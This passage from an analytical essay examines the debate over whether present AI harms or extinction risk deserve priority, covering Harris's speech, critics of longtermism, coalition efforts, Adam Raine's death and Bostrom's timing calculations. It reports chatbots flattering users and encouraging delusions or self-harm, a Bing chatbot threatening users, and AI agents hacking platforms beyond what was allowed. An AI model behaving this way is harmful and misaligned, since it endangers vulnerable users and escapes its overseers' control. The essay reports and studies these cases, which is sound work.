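This argument has no bearing on whether extinction would be worse than a wrongful arrest. Wealthy people can be right about that, and extinction would kill them too. But deciding what to work on first also means deciding who bears which risks and burdens, and the people affected can reasonably expect a say in that. The argument is hard to answer when it is limited to this claim. It also applies to the critics, since gig workers might not rank the harms as Gebru does.

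### Harris and the word "existential"

The best-known reply to the ranking came from US Vice President Kamala Harris, who accepted that AI could be catastrophic. According to a White House note to reporters, reproduced by the American Presidency Project (2023), a first aim of her London speech was to define AI safety to cover everything from potential catastrophes to existing discrimination. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons. She said that people called these threats existential because they could endanger humanity's existence, and that they "demand global action".

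Then she turned to threats that "to many people, also feel existential". She asked whether it was not existential for an old man when his health plan drops him because of a faulty algorithm, for a woman when her abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, or for the family of the young father in prison. She also asked whether a flood of disinformation was not existential for democracy.

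The word "existential" sets catastrophic risk above other concerns, and Harris asked whose existence it referred to. She could do this without citing figures or disputing anyone's forecast. Anyone who disagreed had to imagine telling the woman with the violent partner that the threat to her was not existential. Whittaker had used the word in the same way against Geoffrey Hinton that May, but Harris could attach policy to it. In the same speech she announced a US AI Safety Institute and an initial $200 million from ten philanthropies for purposes that included workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

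The drawback is that "existential" now covers losses of very different kinds. The father may lose his job and years with his children, but he will probably come home, and his country will still be there. This usage erases Nick Bostrom's distinction between a disaster that is terminal for a person and one that is terminal for humanity, and a minister planning for the second would need a new name for it. Harris's statement that the harms "feel" existential was a claim about experience, and surely a true one, but in her questions she dropped "feel" and asked whether the harms were existential.

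Harris called present victims' troubles "additional threats" and concluded that governments must manage "all these dangers", but she never said that present victims should come first. Her speech therefore supports a broad definition of AI safety more than it supports putting everyday harms first. The Spectator Australia's *Kamala Harris doesn’t get AI* (2023), which took it as generally agreed that AI was the most important issue facing humanity, dismissed the speech as "14 minutes of waffle".

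Others have since stretched the word "existential" further. The headline of Goodman's (2026) interview with Gebru, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, applies it to the people blamed for the harm. Harris at least used the word about people whose lives were falling apart, but in the headline it means little more than "serious".

### Money, attention and lawmakers' time

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in the science magazine Undark in 2023 that people can deal with both kinds of harm "in theory", but that in practice money and attention are finite. He thought the signatories of the extinction statement had partly admitted this by using the word "priority".

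Loi and colleagues think the conflict is built into longtermist reasoning. They say the two sides can't compromise while one framework "is designed to override the other", because longtermists add up the interests of all future generations and the total far outweighs any present harm. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, had directed to AI safety research. The criticism doesn't apply to people who warn about AI but count only the interests of those now alive.

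Lawmakers' time may also be a better example than money, because it is closer to a single limited resource that different AI harms compete for. Open Philanthropy grew out of a charity evaluator, and if it gave up on AI safety, it might well fund mosquito nets rather than lawyers for gig workers. Kayser-Bril (2026) notes in the AlgorithmWatch article *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that a US government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. By September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the words of the extinction statement and praising the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pressed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

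The order of events is consistent with his account but doesn't prove it. European governments had their own reasons to regulate local AI firms lightly, and the Act still became law in 2024.

Several prominent people who warn about future AI harms also work on present ones, or have done. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the pause letter, had earlier helped write the Montreal Declaration, a 2018 set of principles on matters such as privacy and equity. The pause letter's call for watermarks also suggests concern about present harms. These examples answer the accusation that such people don't care about present harms. Calo's point still holds, because a person who cares about both kinds of harm has to choose which to work on first.

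### Warnings that suit the companies

Calo saw two ways industry insiders might gain if the public focuses on extinction. First, they might spend less, because fixing bias, surveillance and lost work is expensive, while responding to a distant threat might take only "vague whitepapers", some workshops and donations to friendly laboratories. Second, they get free advertising, which Tim Miller also complained about, because people worry about being left behind without such a powerful product.

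Loi and colleagues argue that if superintelligence stays under control, investors' profits are safe, and if it doesn't, nobody will survive to need them. Warnings about superintelligence therefore cost investors nothing in the near term, whereas a judgment against discriminatory software would cost them money this year. AI Now argues that the warnings also feed an arms race, because a government that believes AI is that dangerous will want to have it before China does.

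Kayser-Bril compares AI executives with the heads of American cigarette companies, who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to evidence of harm by calling for more research. He says AI executives instead draw attention to future threats, which makes current ones look small. He thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked and "pushed ahead" than that they planned it together.

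This weaker version of the charge is the better one, because a company can profit from a warning it did not invent, even if the people giving it are sincere. Calo himself thought most signatories of the extinction statement were "genuinely concerned". Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, insisting that his warning "is not a marketing stunt". A writer in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* called the insiders' probabilities "bullshitting and spitballing" but still thought critics on the left were too quick to dismiss the warnings as a scare. Kayser-Bril also mentions that the nuclear industry never advertised its catastrophic risks. That can count in the warners' favour, since other industries would presumably have tried predicting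 that their products may kill everyone if it were good marketing.

A sincere executive can still support rules that suit his employer. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Congress for a new agency that would issue a limited number of licences to AI developers. Vertesi and colleagues point out that established firms often benefit from rules they help to write, as railway owners once did. But people on either side can have such a motive. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also said that speculative predictions should not crowd out nearer problems. That view suited Meta, which had not signed the extinction statement.

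The rules companies accept after giving the warning are more informative. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and several technology executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a set of voluntary safety standards. Two days later, in the interview with Goodman, Gebru accused AI leaders of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that they would not be "liable through existing laws". She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Earlier in the year, when Anthropic amended a core safety commitment, Heidy Khlaaf said in remarks collected by the AI Now Institute that the company had always fallen short in preventing human harm.

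Executives who tell the public that their industry could kill everyone and then sign standards they are free to ignore deserve this criticism. It counts far more against the companies than against the forecast. Coxon, who believed the forecast, also accused the companies of "gambling with our lives."

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

AlgorithmWatch's September 2025 paper is less critical of concern about long-term AI risks than the 2023 DAIR letter. Loi and colleagues say they take these risks seriously and consider company testing for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers justified. They object to making AGI the sole focus and to treating its arrival as settled. In their view, once people assume that superintelligence is coming, people debate how to align it and stop asking which systems they want and who should build them.

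AlgorithmWatch also suggests another way disaster could happen, in which human rights violations wear down democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against existential threats. It considers this about as plausible as an AI escaping control, but concedes that the claim of bias against such slower risks needs empirical research, so this argument is open to its own complaint about speculation. AlgorithmWatch proposes an impact assessment that compares risks systematically, states its own limits and includes the views of varied groups of people. It is therefore willing to weigh harms, as long as the people who suffer them take part.

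The AI Now Institute has shifted its emphasis from victims to power. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so large and vague that it takes priority by default. In the institute's *Facing a Changing Industry, AI Activists Rethink Their Strategy*, co-executive director Amba Kak says she wants people to see AI as something that affects their "material lives".

Vertesi and colleagues have taken this furthest. They describe AI safety as one of five "decoys" that hold critics' attention while investors and companies build up their power. But they warn that biased algorithms and suicides involving chatbots, which they call "reprehensible harms", can serve the industry in the same way. They would rather see stronger antitrust enforcement and higher taxes on capital gains. This is also a ranking, and a bereaved parent might notice that it puts her child's death below the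 ownership of data centres. They say they don't wish to denigrate work on such harms, a disclaimer the AI safety community also makes.

The warnings of September 2026 revived the older complaint. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that constant talk of the end of the world had made things worse. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* quotes Bender lamenting "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Its writer noticed that when Hinton told the BBC that a figure above 10% was "not unreasonable", the interviewer answered only, "Wow. Oh my god."

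Gebru has since argued that national security is a distraction too. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports that she told CNN a focus on rivalry between countries and on hypothetical autonomous machines was pushing discrimination and opaque decisions into the background. She wants citizens to help decide which technologies get built.

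## The case for refusing to choose between the two

Some people who take extinction seriously think it is a mistake to argue over which harm comes first. They believe today's harms and the feared catastrophe have the same causes, so the same laws would reduce both. They also doubt either group of campaigners is strong enough to get those laws passed alone.

### Shared causes

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, the volunteers on the 2023 extinction statement, made this case in TIME a few months later, calling the choice between present and future harms a "false dichotomy". They started with the technical problem that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. In one example, a health system wanted software to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The software used past spending as a stand-in for need, and because institutional racism had kept spending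 on Black patients low, it unintentionally discriminated against them. Brauner and Chan fear that a system more capable than people could pursue the wrong goal in the same way, and people could then lose control of it.

They also blame competition and weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted its users. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles for efficiency, then wrongly accused families of fraud and pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty by demanding large repayments.

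The parents of Adam Raine make similar complaints. Adam was a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI, which denies responsibility. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reported that the lawyers promised to prove OpenAI rushed its chatbot to market. Adam's father, Matthew Raine (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, told senators that companies must not be allowed to use "fine print" to cover up signs that a product has hurt a child. Jacob Coxon, whose main fear is human extinction, also complained of haste when he resigned from Anthropic a year later. He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Texas Public Radio, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, 2026).

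But two harms can share a cause and still need different remedies. Brauner and Chan compare AI to climate change, which requires governments to deal with air pollution now as well as worse weather later. Petrol cars cause both smog and warming. A catalytic converter removes much of the pollution that causes smog but none of the carbon dioxide, while an electric car reduces both. Like the converter, a filter that stops a chatbot from discussing suicide methods with teenagers would protect children but do little to stop a later system from escaping control.

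Independent audits, one of Brauner and Chan's four proposals, could serve both causes. Auditors have already found bias in facial recognition, and they could also look for systems that copy themselves or subvert human control. Different specialists would do those two jobs, though, and somebody would have to divide the hours between them. The other proposals are less balanced. Governments that monitored large amounts of computing power would mostly be watching the most advanced systems, and would probably have missed the Dutch risk profiles. Human oversight of critical decisions would have helped the Dutch families if officials had been willing to overrule the software. Moving money from making AI smarter to making it safer and studying its social effects could help either cause, depending on who spends it. Brauner and Chan concede that work on the two problems sometimes differs.

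Stricter liability also works better against some harms than others. The Raines can sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives other companies a reason to be careful with teenagers. An extinction would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit, so liability would reduce that risk only indirectly, if companies that feared smaller lawsuits became more careful about everything.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the case for extinction by superintelligence, but in an October 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology they agreed with effective altruists that governments invest far too little in protecting against catastrophes. In 2019, experts convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a virus that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and put the cost of adequate preparation at one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. Governments never carried out most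 of the recommendations that at least 11 high-level panels have made on pandemics since 2009. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI amplifies weaknesses like this one, and that governments also neglect cybersecurity and slower damage such as the decline of journalism.

They and the AI safety community could therefore lobby together for pandemic defences. But they object when people treat engineered pandemics as a problem for alignment researchers to solve. A minister might hear from both camps that many AI harms share a root cause, and then find that the AI safety community wants better-behaved models while the other camp wants hospitals to be better prepared.

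The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh hopes to avoid this problem by widening what "AI safety" means. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes her review, with Balint Gyevnar, of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical fixes. She would treat AI as the latest in a line of dangerous technologies that includes aircraft and medicines. This would make coalitions easier to build, because security engineers and ethicists would see others recognise their expertise.

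The review covers papers up to November 2023, and journals are a poor source for much of what worries the AI safety community. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed experts in person because many of the field's ideas "exist only in people's heads" and in lunchtime conversations. Still, the review's numbers show that many researchers already do the kind of safety work that critics of extinction talk say they want.

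### Who would join

A coalition would be hard to hold together if worrying about jobs stopped people from worrying about extinction. Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes figures that the American pollster David Shor released after Coxon's resignation. Of the voters Shor polled, 80% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job loss within ten years, and 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The figures add up to 144%, so at least 44% of them must believe both. That doesn't show that one worry increases the other, because people who dislike AI companies may agree with any bad thing a pollster suggests about AI.

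According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (April 2026), the movement may need ordinary voters to get what it wants. A protest outside Anthropic's office that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men. They wanted company heads to promise to pause if everyone else did, a demand that is hard to get excited about. The AI safety community used to worry that if it took up ordinary concerns, legislators would ignore the risk of extinction. Transformer suggests that these concerns may instead be a "gateway" to it. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said that they were what people "are feeling right now", and that such people might still believe in Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films.

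The same article links the movement's narrowness to an attack that April, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about extinction risk. Transformer says the attack may have been foreseeable, because the AI safety community had raised the alarm before it built a movement through which frightened people could act. One man's alleged crime is weak evidence for that, and large movements have violent members too. The money on the other side is a better argument for breadth. Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups that supports AI-friendly candidates, has reported raising more than $75 million, which makes it risky for its opponents to campaign separately.

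Allies can also come from different political parties. A reader replying to Transformer warned that a purely left-wing movement would not move a right-wing administration. Brendan and Randan Steinhauser, two experienced Republican campaigners, are recruiting Republicans, parents and religious leaders to prevent an AI catastrophe. In a November 2026 podcast with them, *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, Shapira doubted that modest bills and protests against data centres would lead to action fast enough. The Steinhausers argued that such efforts build the coalition that will eventually regulate superintelligence. Both sides were judging the smaller causes by what they would do for the larger one, but someone protesting against a data centre because of her water supply might prefer allies who cared about the water.

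A recent campaign combined worries about children with worries about catastrophe. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public supported it. The call drew a wide mix of signatories, including Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and evangelical leaders. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* quotes another signatory, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who asked whether AI also needed to "groom our kids".

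A year later, more than 60 popular video makers launched Team Human with support from the Center for AI Safety. The center's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists deepfakes, mass surveillance and AI's effects on children among the campaign's reasons to slow AI down. According to a press release from the center, the creators had more than 300 million combined subscribers, although many viewers must follow several of the channels.

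The organisers of both campaigns reached far beyond their usual audience. People worried about children gained publicity, but neither statement asks for any protection for children, and a worldwide slowdown would leave today's chatbots on teenagers' phones.

Two California bills on children's chatbots, SB 1119 and AB 2023, come closer to helping both causes. They would require annual assessments of risks to children and changes to stop chatbots from flattering users excessively, according to CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*. Alignment researchers also want to know why companies struggle to train that flattery out.

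### Adam Raine and superintelligence

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has cited Adam Raine's death as a warning about superintelligence. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky explain this kind of argument in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an August 2025 essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The essay's examples are people whose delusions chatbots had encouraged.

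Soares and Yudkowsky observe that a chatbot can explain why it is wrong to flatter someone who is losing touch with reality, and then do exactly that. They ask readers to imagine a man called John who knows that flattery makes psychosis worse but keeps telling his unstable friends that they are geniuses. Even if John helps plenty of other people, and some of his friends might have broken down anyway, it would be reckless to give him great power. Chatbot developers did not want this behaviour. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions within days of users complaining about flattery in April 2025, but the flattery continued for months. Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that companies don't get the behaviour they train for, and that this would be fatal in a far more powerful system.

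Soares and Yudkowsky say they wouldn't be surprised if companies mostly solved the flattery problem, but they think a patch would only hide the underlying weirdness. In OpenAI's tests, the share of flattering replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% with GPT-5. If companies' failure to fix the flattery is evidence for Soares and Yudkowsky's theory, success should be at least some evidence against it.

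They write that the harm to these people is "tragic, but that isn't why we're highlighting this case." That is honest, but a grieving relative could reasonably find it cold.

It isn't wrong in itself to use a death to make a point, and bereaved parents do it deliberately. Matthew Raine, who co-founded a foundation in his son Adam's name, told a Senate panel that "by speaking out we can prevent the same suffering for families across the country," according to Bloomberg Government's *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing* (2025). Megan Garcia and Sewell Setzer Jr., whose 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with AI chatbots, speak publicly for a similar reason. In CBN's *AI Warning*, Garcia said she never thought AI could "form a wedge between us and our child". These parents are warning about companion chatbots that other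 children are using now.

Soares and Raine draw different lessons from the same kind of event. Soares argues that the developers tried to prevent the behaviour and couldn't. Raine told CBS News that the chatbot's "fake empathy" and its habit of calling itself "I" were "a design choice". Orlins, in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, adds that OpenAI removed self-harm from its published list of forbidden content two months before Adam died. Both accounts can be true, since a company may be reckless to sell something it can't control. But someone who retells Adam's story only as evidence of strange machine behaviour leaves out the decisions his parents want a court to examine.

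The Raines would also accept a different remedy from Soares and Yudkowsky. Maria Raine said of ChatGPT, "It should never talk to anyone the way it was talking to Adam." If OpenAI achieved that, it would have done much of what the Raines want, but Soares and Yudkowsky would be about as frightened as before. An advocate who cites Adam and also campaigns for the chatbot rules his parents want is treating his death as important in itself. One who mentions him and moves straight to superintelligence is using him as an illustration, and should at least admit it, as Soares and Yudkowsky do.

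People who dislike talk of extinction can also use victims' stories to make their own argument. Orlins, a public defender in Manhattan, tells Adam's story partly to complain that words such as "alignment" and "existential" have made the debate over AI safety too abstract. She describes the lawsuit in detail and wants stronger guardrails, so she is closer to the family's aims than Soares is, but the complaint about vocabulary is hers rather than theirs. When CBS asked Matthew Raine about priorities, he said AI companionship should be "the top thing that we're talking about in AI", ahead of jobs and data centres' energy use. Bereaved parents rank harms too, and a coalition that wanted their support would have to accommodate their priorities.

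### Bills, budgets and headlines

The main objection to refusing to choose is that people eventually have to vote on a bill or divide a budget, and then they rank the harms anyway. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes the Great American AI Act, a 2026 draft by US representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law and strengthened the government's AI testing centre. In exchange, AI companies would have got something they had long wanted, a federal override of many state AI laws.

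Maria Raine has travelled to Albany to support New York bills, and her husband thinks the federal government is moving too slowly. If the override covered laws like these, a campaigner worried mainly about catastrophe might still accept the exchange, while the Raines would have good reason to refuse it. Agreeing that both harms come from haste and secrecy wouldn't help the campaigner or the Raines decide how to lobby.

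Money creates the same difficulty. Leicht expects many AI company employees to become very rich when their employers go public, and some to spend heavily on AI safety policy. Only a handful of Washington groups are ready to receive that money, and he thinks most of them share one narrow set of tactics. If those groups funded a joint campaign with child-safety organisations, they could decide which bill to drop when time ran short, even if the campaign had publicly promised to care for everyone.

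Journalists rank harms too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that swarms of its AI agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face and OpenAI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor say this produced only a "smattering of headlines", far fewer than followed Coxon's resignation and warnings of extinction. They think the hacks attracted little notice because hacking is common and nobody knew of any harm to ordinary people. If a spokesperson warns a reporter about both extinction and faulty welfare software, the headline will probably be about extinction.

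Kasirzadeh's broader definition also contains a ranking of risks. She wants to keep unlikely catastrophes "on the radar" while "foregrounding" the risks that engineers can already measure. That is reasonable, but someone who thinks extinction is likely this decade would not call it neutral. Because she states her ranking openly, that person can at least dispute it.

People who want to work on both kinds of harm could make a more specific commitment. A funder could publish how much it spends on each. Coalition members could promise not to support any bill that gave up another member's protections, even in return for something they badly wanted. That promise would be hard for the AI safety community to keep if a deal like the Great American AI Act came up again, and parents deciding whether to trust the community would learn a lot from whether the community made it.

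In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht suggests a looser arrangement in which some advocates present AI safety as a security issue to people who are tough on crime, while another group seeks alliances over labour policy. Each group could then say honestly what it cared about most. But they could still conflict when Congress took up a single bill, because one group might accept an override that another was fighting.

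## The case for accepting harm in exchange for benefits

Campaigners who argue over which harm to tackle first usually leave AI's benefits out of the comparison, but some company heads, investors and philosophers conclude that people should accept some harm, or some risk of it, to get those benefits. Nick Bostrom, whose early work gave the AI safety community much of its case for caution, has made the most detailed argument of this kind.

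### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, begins with the deaths that will happen if nobody builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. Disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill 170,000 people a day. Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but people who refuse to play Russian roulette avoid the danger, while people who forgo superintelligence still face death from these causes. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient might live for several months, with a small daily risk of dying that grows over time. The operation might kill him at once, but if it succeeds he gains many healthy years.

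To compare the two paths, Bostrom counts years of life. He gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence, which is roughly life expectancy at birth (73) minus the world's median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. The average remaining life would then be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone immediately, launching now raises life expectancy whenever

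(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Even at a 96% risk of extinction, the average person could expect 56 years instead of 40.

Bostrom calls his assumptions conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But the 97% limit depends heavily on his assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The 97% limit also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Discounting future years at 3% a year, Bostrom's medium case, lowers the limit to about 44%.

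He also grants that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, so he uses a formula from health economics in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. This change alone lowers the limit on acceptable risk only to about 93%. Someone more cautious, who thought a doubled life only 7% better than a normal one, would refuse any risk above about 30%.

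The sum also leaves out fates worse than death, such as a few people using an obedient AI to rule everyone else forever.

### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, considering only the interests of people who already exist, which is surprising for a founder of longtermism. If 10^14 people might live in the future, as Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill supposed, each percentage point of extinction risk means 10^12 fewer expected lives, more than a hundred times the number of people now alive. If those lives count, almost any delay that made a launch safer would be worthwhile, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be. Damon Binder found a smaller gap of the same kind in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). He concluded that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who valued their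 own survival should accept more risk.

Bostrom doesn't defend the restriction as correct. A reply that is evidently his, in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* at the forum LessWrong, reads, "I would not argue that this is the correct stance." In a note above the posted version, he asked readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He explained that he had planned a second analysis that counted future people but had set it aside for later work that "might never get done".

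Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among his main influences, was furious. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the restriction a kind of "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a reckless conclusion and then disown it. He thinks Bostrom must answer for what he chose to study first, since a disaster might come before the follow-up does. That complaint about priorities is fair, but it doesn't make the calculation wrong, and many voters who have never heard of longtermism would also put living people first.

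### When to launch

The 97% limit applies only if people must choose between launching now and never launching. Bostrom next lets them wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and safety work cuts that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting a year would lower the risk by 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die each year in Bostrom's model, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so about 2% of people would die because of the wait, roughly offsetting the gain. The formula in his appendix gives a break-even risk of about 19%. Under the model, people should wait until the risk falls to that level and then launch. If the risk started at 50%, they would wait a little over nine years.

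The death rate in this calculation is too high. One death a year for every 40 people would mean 200 million deaths a year, while Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million. The model overstates deaths because it gives everyone the same constant chance of dying, although most people die old. With 62 million deaths a year, the same formula gives a break-even risk of about 6% instead of 19%. Someone who accepts the rest of the argument therefore has a reason to wait longer than its simplest version suggests.

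In his more elaborate models, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after developers build a system capable of AGI, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help them. He summarizes the practical implication as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers would move quickly until they had such a system, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

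The second half of that advice depends on somebody being able to pause. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause would be one in which the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, but he estimates that lead at a few months. If developers hurried to build advanced AI and then raced each other to deploy it, they would have followed only the dangerous half of his advice. Bostrom is also wary of government-imposed pauses, which could push the work into military programmes or become permanent bans. He says that his analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations".

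### How others read the paper

Most people who heard about the argument met a shorter version of it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, headed his summary in *Import AI 445* (2026) "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", though his next line said that a pause might make sense very late on. The headline of the Brazilian report *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* ("everyone dies anyway"; Exame, 2026) says that Bostrom is now betting on AI to save humanity. The article explains that he doesn't recommend launching at once, but it also says that a launch with a 96% chance of extinction would be mathematically justifiable, which is true only if the choice is between launching now and never launching. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* doesn't mention extinction. By contrast, Mindplex's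 *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) used his harbour metaphor as its headline.

Steven Levy, who interviewed Bostrom for Wired in May 2026, erred in the other direction. His article, *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, introduced the paper as postulating that "a small chance" of annihilation might be worth the risk. But Levy raised the most important objection in the interview, after Bostrom repeated his line that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence. Futurism quotes Levy as answering that "in the doomer scenario everybody dies and there's no more people being born". Bostrom replied that he was asking a different question, about what would be best for people now alive.

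Levy's objection shows where the surgery analogy fails. A patient who dies on the operating table is survived by his children and his hospital, but nobody would survive a failed launch of superintelligence. Bostrom's answer is consistent, but in giving it he concedes that his calculation can't settle what humanity should do. His slogan obscures this because "everyone dies" can mean either that a generation dies of old age or that the species ends.

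Häggström's weaker point is that, in some of Bostrom's cases, launching immediately is the best choice in the model even at a 95% risk of extinction. In the simplest timing model, that happens only if safety work reduces the risk by less than about 0.06% a year, which makes waiting almost useless. His stronger point is that the model leaves out what people want. He guesses that the average person, if asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth a thousand-year life, would think the question was crazy. Bostrom's formula allows for only modest caution about gambling on a longer life, and he leaves out any wish for humanity to continue.

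In September 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a related attack from inside the AI safety community. In *Suicidal Compassion*, he warned about utilitarians at AI companies (Hendrycks, 2026). Utilitarians think the right act is whichever produces the most total wellbeing, no matter whose it is. Hendrycks fears that some of those at AI companies imagine "a cosmos filled with blissful AIs" and might risk human extinction to get it.

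Hendrycks's argument doesn't answer Bostrom's paper, which deliberately sets aside the moral status of digital minds, gives AI wellbeing no weight and treats human extinction as a total loss. The danger Hendrycks describes comes from adding up too many beings, whereas Levy and Häggström criticize Bostrom for leaving beings out. Grouping the two together as "philosophers willing to risk extinction" obscures that a utilitarian who expected a long human future would reject Bostrom's conclusion.

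Effective altruists argued over the essay in a forum thread called *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One complained that Hendrycks treated impartial utilitarianism as wrong because he disliked its conclusions, and pointed out that slave owners would have disliked them too. Another noted that people who want blissful AIs would still have to solve alignment first, since a misaligned system would pursue whatever odd goals it had. This argument gives such utilitarians a reason for caution, but no reason to preserve humanity once alignment is solved.

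### A robotaxi, a chatbot and a manifesto

At a San Francisco conference in October 2025, a TechCrunch editor asked Waymo co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana to suppose that self-driving cars had made the roads safer overall. The editor then asked, "Will society accept that? Will society accept a death potentially caused by a robot?" According to Slashdot's *Society Will Accept a Death Caused By a Robotaxi, Waymo Co-CEO Says*, Mawakana answered slowly, "I think that society will," and then treated the question as one for the whole industry. *Waymo's co-CEO on the challenge of scaling robotaxis safely*, a longer report of the interview, quotes her as saying of serious crashes that "we don't say whether, we say when, and we plan for them". She also said that Waymo doesn't think in terms of how many incidents "are allowable".

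Many people found the answer "callous and out of touch", according to the Daily Dot. *Fatalities Are Not Acceptable*, a press release from the personal-injury firm Witherite Law Group, accused her of presenting human death as an "acceptable collateral cost of innovation". But she had predicted how the public would react and had refused to name a tolerable number, so the firm, which has a commercial interest in crashes, was attacking a claim she hadn't made.

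A better objection is that a lower death toll doesn't protect everyone equally. If robotaxis cut deaths from 40,000 to 20,000, some of the 20,000 would be people a human driver would not have hit. Their families would have a legitimate grievance even though the country was safer. Mawakana's call for society to set "a high enough bar on safety" doesn't address that grievance, though compensation and an open investigation would help.

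Sam Altman made his remarks about suicide a month earlier, in an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, shortly after the parents of Adam Raine, the Californian teenager, sued OpenAI. Carlson wanted to hear that Altman felt tormented by his power, according to *‘I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched’* (Roytburg, 2025). Altman said he lost sleep over small decisions about how the model behaves, because they probably affect hundreds of millions of people. He estimated that about 15,000 people a week die by suicide and that, if 10% of them use ChatGPT, 1,500 a week may have talked to it and still killed themselves. "We probably didn't save their lives," he said. "Maybe we could have said something better."

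The World Health Organization's estimate of 720,000 suicides a year gives a slightly lower total, nearly 14,000 a week. The 10% was an assumption about how many of those people use ChatGPT, and doesn't measure how many mentioned suicide to it. But ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* presented the estimate as 1,500 people a week who may be discussing suicide with ChatGPT before they die.

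A listener could hear candour or even remorse in what Altman said. He called Adam's case a "tragedy" and did not claim that ChatGPT's benefits justified these deaths. But he counted people whom the chatbot had failed to save, while the Raines accuse it of encouraging their son. Failing to save a stranger is a less serious charge than helping him to die, and an average over 1,500 unnamed people makes it easy to confuse the two.

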